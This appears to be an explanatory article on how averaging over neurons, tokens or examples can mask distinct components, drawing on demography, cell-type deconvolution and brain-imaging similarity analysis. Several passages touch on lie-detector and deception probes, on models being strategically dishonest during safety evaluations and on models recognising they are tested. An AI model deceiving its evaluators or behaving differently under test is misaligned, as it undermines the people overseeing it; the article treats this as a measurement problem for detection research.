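# Mixtures in pooled neural network activations: when an average over units, tokens or examples hides different components

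## What a pooled activation measures

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers it computes internally. A large model produces too many of these numbers to read one by one, so most measurements pool them. A pooled measurement is a single number or vector made by averaging, summing or taking the maximum over many internal quantities, such as the mean output of a layer's neurons or a lie detector's mean score over all the words of an answer. An average describes the pooled quantities well when they are alike, but when they differ in kind, it can change because the mixture changed, even if the property the researcher wanted to measure did not. Demographers and chemists met this problem decades before anyone studied the internals of language models, and much of the mathematics for handling it comes from them.

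### Activations, features and probes

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many measurable elements called units, such as neurons. A unit's activation is the number it outputs at a given token. The activations of all the units in a layer at one token form a list of numbers called the activation vector, which represents a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

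In transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, the layers communicate through one shared activation vector per token, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a running total: the initial vector for the token plus everything that the layers so far have added to it. (They leave out a rescaling step that real models apply at each layer.)

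A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Early work looked for features in single neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers therefore often look for a feature in a direction in activation space, which is a particular pattern across many units. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) counts four further uses of the word "feature" in the literature, but the direction is the sense that matters most for pooled measurements. To measure how strongly a feature is present, researchers multiply each unit's activation by that unit's weight in the direction and add up the products, so even the reading at a single token is a weighted sum over units.

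Research on this subject often finds directions with one of two tools, a probe or a difference of means. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines a probe as a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's representations to learn whether they contain a certain kind of information. The difference of means needs no training. It is the mean activation vector over examples that have a property, minus the mean over examples that lack it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a lie-detection probe that uses a nearly minimal contrast of this kind. Its makers asked a model "Are you being deceptive?" and subtracted the activations at the answer "No" from those at the answer "Yes". Researchers can also add a direction to the activations to change what the model does, in which case the direction is called a steering vector.

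### What gets pooled

The oldest practice is to average over units, which gives one number for a whole layer. Averaging over tokens is standard in monitoring. For example, the deception probe in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) scores every token of a response, including those in the model's reasoning and final answer, and uses the mean as the response's score. For a linear probe, this is the same as averaging the activation vectors first and scoring the average, so any differences between tokens that are lost in the average vector are also lost in the response's score.

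Most steering vectors use a difference of means, which averages activations over examples. Circuits, the subsets of a network's parts that reproduce its behaviour on a task, involve averages over prompts. Barez and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which a researcher defines a capability by a dataset of prompts that exercise it, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. A circuit can pass this test without being the mechanism the model uses on any particular prompt in the dataset.

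### Two kinds of mixing

In additive mixing, a single observation contains several components whose contributions sum. For example, one pixel of a satellite image may cover some grass, some soil and some road, and analysts model the light that reaches the sensor as a weighted sum of the light from pure grass, pure soil and pure road. This is the classic application in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018). The residual stream can be treated the same way. If features are directions, then the activation vector at a token that is French, legal and part of a question contains a contribution from each of these properties.

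A mixture of groups arises only through averaging. For example, each token in an answer might be either program code or prose, but the mean activation over the answer blends the two in proportion to their token counts.

A mixture of groups and additive mixing are easy to confuse because the average has the same form in both cases, a sum of typical values weighted by their shares. They can be distinguished only by looking at the individual observations. In a mixture of groups, the observations gather around a few centres, and clustering, which sorts observations by similarity, can recover the groups. Clustering does not help much with additive mixing, where observations spread out between the pure cases, because a pixel sorted into "mostly grass" still has soil in it. The analyst instead needs unmixing, which estimates how much of each component each observation contains. Deconvolution is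 the general name for estimating components, shares or both from pooled measurements.

Real data can contain both distinct groups of examples and several components within one example. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a language model to add two three-digit numbers and studied its training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. They suspected that the smooth average curve hid sudden gains in particular skills. When they clustered the examples by their individual loss curves, the groups matched the position of the digit but did not reveal the skill of carrying. This is because one example can depend on several skills learnt at different times, while clustering puts each example in only one group. They then split each example's loss into contributions from separate directions of movement in the model's weights.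 Clustering these contributions revealed carrying as well.

### Composition and within-component effects

Where the groups are known, one can calculate exactly how much of a change in an average comes from the mixture. Suppose component k makes up a share pₖ of the pooled items and has a mean activation of mₖ. The shares sum to one, and the pooled mean is

M = Σ pₖ mₖ

Now take a second condition and mark its values with a prime. The change in the pooled mean is

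M′ − M = Σ (p′ₖ − pₖ) × (mₖ + m′ₖ)/2 + Σ (pₖ + p′ₖ)/2 × (m′ₖ − mₖ)

The sum on the left, the composition effect, adds up each component's change in share times its average mean. The sum on the right, the within-component effect, adds up each component's average share times its change in mean. There is no remainder because the cross terms cancel when the brackets are multiplied out.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this kind of split in 1955 for the difference between two populations' crude rates, as *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) recounts. A country can have a higher death rate than its neighbour because its death rates at each age are higher, or because a larger share of its people are old. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) finds the same split in thermodynamics and in the Price equation of evolutionary biology, and traces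 them all to the product rule.

Suppose a researcher compares a model's honest and deceptive answers by the mean activation of one unit over all tokens. The unit responds to program code, averaging 4 on code tokens and 1 on prose tokens in both kinds of answer. The deceptive answers contain more code, so their mean activation is higher.

| | Code tokens | Prose tokens | Pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|
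| Honest answers | 20%, mean 4 | 80%, mean 1 | 1.6 |
| Deceptive answers, token means unchanged | 60%, mean 4 | 40%, mean 1 | 2.8 |
| Deceptive answers, both token means lower by 0.5 | 60%, mean 3.5 | 40%, mean 0.5 | 2.3 |

The pooled mean rises from 1.6 to 2.8 even though the token means are unchanged, and a researcher could easily report that the unit responds to deception. The formula gives a composition effect of 0.4 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.2, which is the whole difference, and a within-component effect of zero.

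The calculation also works for vectors, so it applies to the difference of means. In the example, the composition part of the "deception direction" is 0.4 times the difference between the mean code vector and the mean prose vector, so a probe that uses this direction partly detects code.

Some studies use a version with three terms. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of why job advertisements became less exposed to AI, weights the change in shares by the old means and the change in means by the old shares, and reports the remainder as an interaction. If only the code mean in the example falls, from 4 to 3.5, the pooled mean of the deceptive answers is 2.5, which is 0.9 above that of the honest answers. The three-term version gives +1.2 for composition, −0.1 within components and −0.2 for the interaction. The symmetric formula gives +1.1 and −0.2, because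 it assigns half of the interaction to each side. This even split is a convention, but not an arbitrary one, because it averages the results of changing the shares first and changing the means first. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, generalize this idea with the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could enter.

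The formula's result depends on the groups the analyst chose. Suppose half of the code tokens are Python, with a mean activation of 6, and half are SQL, with a mean of 2. If the code mean falls from 4 to 3.5, the formula counts the fall as a within-component effect, but it could come entirely from a drop in Python's share of the code from 50% to 37.5%. In that case, treating Python and SQL as separate groups would show the same fall as a composition effect. A within-component effect is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the component is uniform, and for activations that evidence is often weak.

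The formula also requires every component to occur in both conditions, because otherwise the change in its mean can't be calculated. The labour study compares only job types that appear in both periods. In interpretability, there may be no overlap. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A typical training set contrasts test prompts in benchmark format with ordinary requests in casual wording, and a probe can reach nearly 100% accuracy on it from the format alone. No calculation on such data can separate the effect of format from that of testing. The study addressed this by adding casual test prompts and benchmark-style ordinary requests, the two missing combinations.

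### Reversal and cancellation

In the last row of the table, activation is 0.5 lower in deceptive answers than in honest ones for both code and prose tokens. The pooled mean is still 0.7 higher for deceptive answers, because the difference in composition raises it by 1.2 while the within-component effect lowers it by 0.5.

This is Simpson's paradox, or Simpson's reversal, in which an association that holds in every subgroup changes sign in the aggregate. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gives the well-known case of two kidney stone treatments, in which the treatment with the higher overall recovery rate did worse for both small and large stones. The paper also lists a milder variant, named after the statistician Yule, in which the subgroups show no association but the aggregate does. The middle row of the table is an example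 of this variant.

Zhou and colleagues give a computing example with the same structure as the token example. An online service runs in two data centres. Within a minute, the stronger centre's successes go from 40 in 50 requests to 45 in 50, and the weaker centre's go from 10 in 20 to 55 in 100. Both success rates rise, yet the overall rate falls from 71.4% to 66.7% because the weaker centre now handles most of the requests. By the symmetric formula, composition accounts for −12.4 percentage points of the change and the within-component effect for +7.6.

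The pooled figure is accurate in such cases. The deceptive answers in the table do have the higher average, so a detector that flags high averages would work on them. It would fail if the share of code no longer correlated with deception. On answers that are half code and half prose, the honest ones would average 2.5 and the deceptive ones 2.0, so the detector would rank them in the wrong order.

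A pooled mean can also mislead when composition stays fixed, because changes within components can cancel. If five of a layer's ten units rise by 2 and the other five fall by 2 when the model deceives, the layer's mean stays the same. Every unit has the same share in both conditions, so the composition effect is zero. The within-component effect is also zero because its terms cancel when summed. Yet the mean absolute change is 2. An unchanged average is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, and it helps to check the formula's separate terms before their sum.

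An average can have a shape that none of its components has. A language model's average loss falls along a smooth curve during training, close to a power law. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stays flat, drops within a short stretch of training, and then levels off. These drops come at different times, many early and fewer later, so the average over tokens is a smooth curve.

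### Why unmixing has no unique answer

So far we have assumed that the components are known. That is reasonable for code and prose, since anyone can label the tokens. Often, though, nobody knows the components, and we have to estimate them from the same measurements they are supposed to explain.

Put the observations side by side as the columns of a matrix X, with one row per unit. Additive mixing then means that X = WH. Each column of W is the signature of one component, the pattern of activation that it produces when it occurs alone. Each column of H lists how much of every component one observation contains. The trouble is that for any invertible matrix Q

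WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H)

so that the signatures WQ with the amounts Q⁻¹H fit the data exactly as well as the originals. There are infinitely many such Q. Fu and colleagues point out that the product WQ generally consists of mixtures of the true signatures, which makes it useless for interpretation even though the fit is perfect.

Additive mixing and a mixture of groups can fit the same activations equally well. Suppose two units have activations (2, 1) in one observation and (1, 2) in another. Component A may activate only the first unit, with signature (1, 0), and component B only the second, with signature (0, 1), so that each observation contains some of both. Or the signatures may be (2, 1) and (1, 2), so that each observation is a pure case of one component.

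Further assumptions can narrow the choice. One is non-negativity, which means that no signature or amount falls below zero. This suits light, word counts and the outputs of some kinds of neuron, but not the residual stream, where activations can be positive or negative. On its own, non-negativity rules out neither account of the small example. It narrows the choice much more when the shares also vary. For example, producing a third observation, (1, 0), from the signatures (2, 1) and (1, 2) would take two thirds of the first and minus one third of the second, which violates non-negativity. With (0, 1) as a fourth observation, A and B are the only signatures still possible, apart from changes in their order and scale.

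The data now contain a pure sample of each component, a condition that Fu and colleagues call separability. This is demanding, but a weaker condition also works. The amounts need not include pure cases if they spread widely enough towards them. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) quotes the theorem that an exact non-negative factorisation is unique, again up to order and scale, if both matrices are "sufficiently scattered" in this sense. But if every observation contains the components in the same proportions, all columns of X are multiples of one vector and no method can separate the components.

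Fu and colleagues show the practical difference with 1,683 news articles. A method with a uniqueness guarantee returned five word lists that clearly match five news stories, including a strike at General Motors and a school shooting in Arkansas. An established method without a known guarantee spread the vocabulary of the 1998 White House scandal over several lists.

Sparsity is the assumption that each observation contains only a few components. Sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, rely on it. In the two-unit example, given only (2, 1) and (1, 2), a preference for few components per observation selects the account in which each observation is pure, which is wrong if the true components are A and B. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the features found by sparse autoencoders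 are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. Independent component analysis assumes independence, meaning that the amount of one component carries no information about the amount of another. Text often violates this assumption because topics, styles and formats tend to occur together.

Measuring each component's signature alone helps the most, because it fixes W. Only one H then fits the data exactly, provided that no signature is a weighted sum of the others. Geneticists estimate the shares of cell types in a tissue sample this way. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so some signatures must be weighted sums of others, and many H fit the data even when every signature is known.

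## Gene expression in bulk tissue

Biologists face the mixture problem in tissue samples. Their advantage over interpretability researchers is that they can measure the components separately and check whether a correction gives the right answer.

A cell uses a gene by making RNA copies of it, and the number of copies is the gene's expression. Bulk RNA sequencing counts the copies in a whole piece of tissue, so each gene's measurement is an average over thousands or millions of cells of many types. If a disease kills neurons or draws immune cells into a tumour, these averages shift even when no surviving cell has changed. Single-cell sequencing avoids the problem by measuring cells one at a time, but its cost limits large studies of patients, so biologists still try to recover the cell types from bulk data.

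### Fitting shares to known signatures

Reference-based deconvolution treats a sample as a weighted sum of cell types whose typical expression is already known:

b = Sp + error

The vector b is the bulk profile, with one number per gene. Each column of S is one cell type's signature, which is its average expression of every gene. The vector p lists the cell types' shares, which cannot be negative and must sum to one. This is the earlier equation X = WH for a single sample, with W measured in advance.

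Tsoucas, Dong and colleagues build S from single-cell data in *Accurate estimation of cell-type composition from gene expression data* (2019). They cluster the cells by expression and treat each cluster as a cell type. Then they find marker genes, whose expression differs between clusters, and average each gene's expression within each cluster. S usually has far more genes than cell types, so no set of amounts fits the bulk profile exactly, and they choose the non-negative amounts with the smallest squared error. Dividing each amount by the total gives that cell type's share.

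Plain least squares gives little weight to rare cell types and genes with low expression, because errors in either add little to the total error. Tsoucas and colleagues propose DWLS, which divides each gene's error by the gene's predicted expression so that the fit minimizes relative errors. The predictions depend on the estimated cell-type shares, so DWLS repeats the fit until both stop changing.

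Suppose a tissue has two cell types and we measure two genes. Type A has the expression signature (10, 2) and type B has (2, 6). A healthy sample with equal parts of both has the bulk profile (6, 4), and a diseased sample with 25% A and 75% B has (4, 5). Expression of gene 1 is a third lower in the diseased sample, but cells of each type express both genes at the same levels in both samples, so under the composition formula the whole difference is a composition effect.

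Fitting S to the two profiles returns the correct shares, 50/50 and 25/75. The last step is to adjust the comparison for these shares, for example by subtracting the predicted profile Sp from each sample and comparing the remainders, which are both zero here. With many samples, analysts can instead add the shares as covariates to the regression that tests each gene for a difference between healthy and diseased tissue.

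Tsoucas and colleagues tried the method on mouse intestinal cells after a treatment that pushes stem cells to turn into other types. They estimated from the bulk data that the treatment cut the average share of stem cells from 53.3% to 1.76%. The estimates agreed with single-cell measurements from the same experiment. Someone who saw only the bulk averages could have concluded that the cells had switched off their stem-cell genes.

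### A cell type missing from the reference

The fit depends on a complete list of cell types. Suppose a third type, C, with signature (8, 8), makes up 20% of a sample and the rest is equal parts A and B. The bulk profile is then (6.4, 4.8). If S lists only A and B, the best fit is 0.51 of A and 0.63 of B, which rescales to 45% and 55%, although the true ratio of A to B is 50/50. The fit is also perfect, so no leftover error warns of the omission. (With more genes than cell types there would usually be some leftover error, but noise produces that too.)

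The estimate leans towards B because C's signature equals 0.57 of A plus 1.14 of B, so each C cell adds about half an A cell and slightly more than one B cell to the fit. Forcing the shares to sum to one during the fit happens to give 50/50 in this example, but it would give 54/46 if C's signature were (8, 4).

If C is an immune cell that enters only diseased tissue, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the disease shifts the balance from A to B, and would then adjust every other gene for that shift.

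In *Benchmarking of cell type deconvolution pipelines for transcriptomics data* (2020), Avila Cobos, Alquicira-Hernandez and colleagues measured errors of this kind by combining single cells from human blood and pancreas in known proportions, with 1,000 mixtures per dataset. They then deleted one cell type at a time from the reference. In blood, deleting any one of four other types made the typical error in the estimated share of T cells three to six times as large. None of the four methods tested this way gave accurate shares when a type was missing.

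The errors were largest for cell types that resembled the missing one. When Avila Cobos and colleagues deleted monocytes, the largest error was in dendritic cells, whose expression correlates with that of monocytes at 0.94. In one dataset, pancreatic acinar cells resembled no other cell type, and deleting them distorted the shares of all the others. One method, EPIC, allows for an unknown cell type, but only in tumours, because it relies on marker genes that cancer cells do not express.

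### Simulated mixtures that are too easy

The standard way to test deconvolution is to add up the expression of single cells, which produces any number of mixtures with known shares of each cell type. But Hu and Chikina (2024), in *Heterogeneous pseudobulk simulation enables realistic benchmarking of cell-type deconvolution methods*, found that the task becomes too easy when cells are drawn at random from all the patients in a dataset, as is usual. Each mixture contains hundreds of cells, so the average expression of each cell type is nearly identical across mixtures and only the shares vary much. In real tissue, cells of the same type also differ between patients.

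Such differences can distort the estimated shares. If one patient's A cells express gene 1 at 12 instead of 10, an equal mixture has the profile (7, 4), and fitting the standard signatures to it gives 57% A and 43% B. A change inside the cells now looks like a change in composition, which is the opposite of the original problem.

Hu and Chikina made more realistic mixtures by taking all the cells of one type in a mixture from a single patient, which brought the variance of gene expression close to that of real bulk samples. When they compared methods on mixtures from eight tumour datasets, accuracy was lower for every method than with random mixtures. Random mixtures of head and neck cancer cells had hardly distinguished the combinations of reference and regression method, since all of them reached a correlation of at least 0.98 between estimated and true shares. The differences in accuracy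 were larger with realistic mixtures.

BayesPrism, which allows for several states within one cell type, ranked first on five of the eight datasets. Some methods that use only the identity of the marker genes, not their exact expression levels, also performed well, although they estimated the absolute shares less accurately. Methods with no reference ranked near the bottom on every dataset. When only the shares vary, mixtures form a geometric shape with the pure cell types at its corners. These methods depend on finding that shape, and any other variation obscures it.

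### Tests on real tissue

In *Evaluating deconvolution methods using real bulk RNA-expression data for robust prognostic insights*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) used 20 breast cancer samples that had both single-cell and bulk data. They treated the cell-type proportions from the single-cell data as the truth and ran the same deconvolution methods on the real bulk profiles and on simulated ones. The methods were more accurate on the simulated profiles. Their rankings also agreed less between simulated and real data than within either kind (p < 0.001), so the method that ranks first on simulated data may not be the best choice for real tissue.

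For most bulk samples, nobody knows the true shares of each cell type. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second test that needed only the direction of change, using 5,891 samples from 18 groups of patients. They checked whether each method agreed with single-cell data about which cell types were more or less common in, for example, tumours than in normal tissue, and whether the findings repeated in other patients. ReCIDE came first and BayesPrism second, but ReCIDE is their own method, which is a reason for some caution.

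Huuki-Myers, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark of cellular deconvolution methods using a multi-assay dataset*, obtained the shares by microscopy. They cut adjacent slices from 19 blocks of postmortem prefrontal cortex from 10 donors. They used fluorescent markers to count the cells of each type on some slices. They extracted RNA from others and prepared it in six ways, which gave 110 usable bulk samples. The table compares their results with the average ranks from the tumour study, where 1 is best.

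| Method | Correlation with microscopy, cortex (Huuki-Myers and colleagues) | Average rank, tumours (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Bisque | 0.538 | excluded |
| hspe | 0.532 | not tested |
| CIBERSORTx (CIBERSORT in tumours) | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| MuSiC | 0.051 | 4.71 |
| BayesPrism | 0.009 | 1.71 |
| DWLS | 0 | 3.71 |
| ReCIDE | not tested | 1.29 |

BayesPrism did well in real and simulated tumours, but its estimates in cortex had almost no relation to the microscope counts. The choice of genes is probably part of the reason. The main cortex comparison used the same 151 marker genes for every method, but BayesPrism normally uses all genes, and its estimates improved substantially when Huuki-Myers and colleagues ran it that way. MuSiC also improved, to a correlation of 0.36, when they supplied the size of each cell type's nuclei. Larger cells tend to contain more RNA, so without a correction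 for size, the fit estimates shares of RNA instead of shares of cells.

Bisque's lead also depended on the reference. Its correlation fell from 0.538 to 0.179 when the reference came from a different study, with three donors and a different mix of cell types. Li and colleagues left Bisque out of their comparison because they noticed that its estimates changed with the proportions of cells in the reference. A method like this can look accurate only because the reference has nearly the same composition as the sample.

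Even the microscope counts are an imperfect standard. They were compared with the cell-type shares from single-nucleus sequencing of the same blocks, and the correlation was 0.813 for inhibitory neurons but −0.414 for the cells that line blood vessels. Both techniques miss or misclassify some cells, so a disagreement with either one is not always due to an error in the deconvolution.

The better methods also estimate the direction of a change more reliably than its size. In the colon data of Li and colleagues, single-cell sequencing gave a median B-cell share of 10% in normal tissue and 3.1% in tumours. In bulk samples from other patients, BayesPrism estimated 17.1% and 8.7%, and ReCIDE estimated 18.4% and 17.6%. Both methods detected a significant fall, but ReCIDE's was less than an eighth as large as the fall in the single-cell data. Adjusting for composition depends on the size of the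 fall, so an adjustment based on ReCIDE's estimates could leave most of the composition effect in place.

### Why the shares have to vary

Even an analyst who knows the shares exactly may be unable to tell which cell type changed. Suppose other genes establish that the shares are 50/50, and the diseased profile is (7, 4) instead of (6, 4). The A cells may have raised gene 1 from 10 to 12, or the B cells may have raised it from 2 to 4. More samples with the same shares would not distinguish these cases, but a diseased sample with 25% A cells would, because gene 1 would average 4.5 if the A cells had changed and 5.5 if the B cells had.

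Fishman, Gowri and colleagues (2026), in *Count Bridges Enable Modeling and Deconvolving Transcriptomic Data*, studied this dependence in a simulation. Count Bridges is a generative model that can learn to produce individual profiles from only sums over groups. They drew points from five components, summed them in groups, and trained the model on the sums. They also gave the model each point's component label, so it had to learn what the components look like but not how common they are. The model performed worse as the groups' shares of the components became more similar and as the groups became larger.

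Large random groups of cells from one population all have nearly the same composition. If two cell types are equally common, the share of either one varies between groups with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points for groups of 10 cells, but only 1.6 points for groups of 1,000. Bulk samples are far larger, so they provide information about individual cell types only if composition differs between patients or regions of tissue. Collecting more samples with the same composition mostly reduces noise.

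### Networks have no single-cell reference

A neural network is in some ways easier to study than tissue. Researchers can record every unit at every token, whereas preparing tissue can lose some cells. If they can return to the individual values, they don't need to unmix a mean over units or tokens. They also choose the inputs, so they can vary the share of program code or French text as widely as they like.

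Researchers who study neural networks lack an independent S. A biologist can take one cell out of a tissue and sequence it alone, but many units in a network are polysemantic, and researchers have no comparable way to isolate a feature and measure it. They therefore usually have to use methods that work without a reference, like those that did badly on Hu and Chikina's realistic mixtures. Synthetic benchmarks for sparse autoencoders supply known signatures, but, as with simulated tissue, a method's rank on them may not hold on real data. Researchers also can't confirm that a list of features is complete, and a missing feature could distort the estimates for features that resemble it, as the missing monocytes did for dendritic cells.

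## Whole layers compared by a single score

Researchers often ask whether two networks represent the same things, or whether a network resembles a part of the brain. The units of one system rarely match those of another one to one, so researchers summarise each layer or brain region in a form that doesn't depend on which unit is which. They then compare the summaries with a single score, which pools over all the units. Two experiments tested such scores on artificial networks, where the experimenters could record every unit and knew the right answer in advance.

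### How RSA and CKA work

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the researcher presents the same stimuli, such as photographs, to two systems. For each system, they measure the distance between every pair of stimuli in activation space and put the distances in a table with one row and one column per stimulus. The score is the correlation between the two tables. The systems can have different numbers of units because only the stimuli have to match.

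A common choice is the squared distance. For stimuli s and t, it is

D(s, t) = Σ (aⱼ(s) − aⱼ(t))²

where aⱼ(s) is the activation of unit j for stimulus s and the sum runs over units. Squared differences can't cancel, as changes in a plain mean can. But each unit counts in proportion to how much its activation varies, and ten copies of a unit count ten times.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses products instead of distances. In its linear form, the researcher first subtracts each unit's mean over the stimuli. For each pair of stimuli, they then multiply the two activations of every unit and add up the products, which gives a table K(s, t). The score for networks A and B is

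CKA = Σ K_A(s, t) K_B(s, t) / √(Σ K_A(s, t)² × Σ K_B(s, t)²)

with each sum over all s and t. It is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common.

### What averaging does to distances

RSA comes from neuroscience, where the data are often already averages. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and each voxel's signal reflects tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons.

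Suppose a brain region has only two units, and three stimuli produce the activations (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The first two stimuli are the farthest apart, with a squared distance of 8, while the third has a squared distance of 4 from each of them. A voxel that averages the two units has the values 1, 1 and 2. The first two stimuli, which were the farthest apart, now look identical, and the third has a squared distance of 1 from both.

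Real voxels probably don't weight all neurons equally, so some of the lost difference survives. Suppose that there are many voxels and that each one weights the units independently and at random, with mean weight μ and variance σ². If dⱼ is the difference in unit j between two stimuli, the expected squared difference in a voxel is

σ² Σ dⱼ² + μ² (Σ dⱼ)²

The σ² term is the true squared distance times a constant, and the μ² term depends only on the change in total activity. If the weights are as often negative as positive, μ is zero and the distances keep their proportions. If the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, μ is 1/2 and σ² is 1/12. The expected squared distance in the example is then 0.67 for the first two stimuli and 1.33 for the other pairs, so the order is still reversed.

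Carlin and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, describe this as a stretching of activation space along the direction in which all units change equally. The stretching increases with the number of units per voxel. With n units and weights between 0 and 1, it multiplies squared distances along that direction by 3n + 1 relative to those at right angles to it, which is a factor of 7 for two units and 301 for a hundred.

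This calculation assumes that neurons with different preferences are randomly mixed in the tissue. But in many brain areas, neighbouring neurons share some preferences and not others. In the primary visual cortex, for example, neighbours respond to the same part of the image but prefer lines at different angles, so a voxel there retains much of the information about a line's position and loses much of the information about its angle.

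### A simulated brain scan of AlexNet

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2016), in *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*, tested how much this matters by treating a neural network as a brain. They simulated fMRI data from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and asked whether someone who saw only that data could tell which of the network's five convolutional layers it came from.

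A convolutional layer consists of maps. Each map is a grid of units that detect the same pattern at different positions in the image, and in AlexNet's first layer the grid is 55 by 55. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen used this layout to build a simple measurement model, which describes how the scanner turns unit activations into data. Each voxel averaged the units around one position in each map, using Gaussian weights that fell off with distance, and then averaged across the maps using random positive weights. For each layer, they simulated 12 subjects, with 500 voxels per subject at random positions. The width of the averaging and the amount of noise differed between subjects, and neither value was available to the analysis.

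The stimuli were 92 photographs of objects, which makes 4,186 pairs. Averaging changed the distances so much that two tables from the same layer with different averaging widths were often less alike than tables from two different layers. Drawing a new set of 500 voxels hardly changed the table, so the distortion was systematic and recording more voxels would not have removed it.

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen analysed the data in three ways. Ordinary RSA correlated the voxels' distance table with the table computed from all the units of each layer. A probabilistic version used the same unaveraged tables but calculated how probable each layer was, given the data and the noise. The last analysis added the measurement model. For each candidate layer and each of 20 averaging widths, it simulated voxels, computed the distance table they would produce without noise, and calculated the probability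 of the observed table. The result for a layer was the average over the widths:

p(data | layer) = (1/20) Σ p(data | layer, widthᵢ)

The widths ran in equal steps from 0 to 16 grid positions. Weighting them equally, which is called a uniform prior, represents having no idea which width is right. The five layers also had equal prior probabilities. The table gives the layer that each analysis favoured for the whole group of 12 subjects.

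| True source of the data | Ordinary RSA | Probabilistic RSA without averaging | Probabilistic RSA with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | correct | correct | correct |
| Layer 2 | correct | layer 3 | correct |
| Layer 3 | wrong layer | correct | correct |
| Layer 4 | wrong layer | layer 3 | correct |
| Layer 5 | correct | layer 3 | correct |

Without the measurement model, the probabilistic analysis gave layer 3 a probability close to 1 even when the data came from layer 2, 4 or 5. It had to divide the probability among five unaveraged layers, although the data had been averaged. Ordinary RSA gave some sign of this mismatch. For layers 2 to 5, the true layer scored lower than a correct model should have at that noise level, and it never beat all its competitors by a statistically significant margin.

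With the measurement model, the analysis identified the right layer for all five groups and for 58 of the 60 individual subjects. The method applies the averaging to every candidate layer and compares the results with the data. This is much easier than deconvolution, which would try to work back from the voxels to the units, but it only works if the true source is among the candidates. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen had no check for the case in which all the candidates are wrong. The same weakness arises when a tissue reference is missing a cell type.

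The test was also favourable because the data came from the same measurement model that the analysis used, with only the width and noise unknown. Real data could be harder, and Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen had not yet tried the method on a real scan.

### The same correction in real brains

Carlin and Kriegeskorte did use real scans. They showed ten people computer-generated faces that varied in their distance from the average face, which determines how distinctive a face is, and in their direction from it, which determines the face's identity. Each person saw 12 faces, each from the left and from the right. Carlin and Kriegeskorte then fitted several models of how neurons might encode faces and tested them on people and faces left out of the fitting.

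Each model came with and without a simple form of averaging. A number between 0 and 1 set how far each unit's response moved towards the mean of all units. At 0 nothing changes, and at 1 only the mean remains. In the two-unit example, a value of 0.5 changes the responses to the three stimuli to (1.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5) and (2, 2). The squared distance between the first two is then 2 and the other two squared distances are 2.5, so moving halfway to the mean is enough to reverse the order.

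In the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, averaging improved the predictions of two models (p < 0.001 and p = 0.032). The first consisted of filters that detect local edges. In the second, each unit's response rose steadily as faces changed in that unit's preferred direction. With averaging, both models explained about as much as the noise in the data allowed. Averaging did not significantly improve two other models, in which each unit preferred one particular face (p = 0.263 and p = 0.096).

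The same participants had also judged how similar the faces looked. Averaging made little difference to how well the models predicted these judgments. This would be expected if averaging corrects for an effect of the scanner, since the judgments involve no voxels.

The study offers averaging over units as another explanation for why much of the visual cortex responds more strongly to distinctive faces. Earlier studies often concluded that it encodes distinctiveness. Suppose one unit's activation is 0 for a narrow face, 1 for an average face and 4 for a wide one, and another unit's is 4, 1 and 0. Their mean is 2, 1 and 2, which is higher for both unusual faces, although each unit responds only to width in one direction. Carlin and Kriegeskorte's two best models produced the same effect without any unit that encoded distinctiveness.

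A similar problem arose with viewpoint. The same face activates different edge filters when turned left or right, but the two sets of filters are mirror images, so their averages are nearly the same. A region built from such filters could therefore seem to recognise a face from either side only because averaging had removed the difference between the views.

The mean was still useful evidence, because it counted against a model that fitted the distances well. This model, one of those with preferred faces, predicted the distances about as well as the two best models. However, its units clustered around the average face, so its mean response fell for distinctive faces, while the measured response rose. The edge filters and the steadily rising units fitted the face area almost equally well, so the study did not show which was the better model.

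### When one feature takes up most of the variance

RSA can mislead even without voxels, because the layer itself contains an additive mixture of features, and the features with the most variance dominate the score.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe an experiment that three of them had published the year before. They trained a small network to report two yes-or-no features of a string of binary inputs. The easy feature was a linear function of the inputs, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network learned both and made no errors on new inputs. Both features also had the same role in its last hidden layer, since a linear classifier read each answer directly from that layer.

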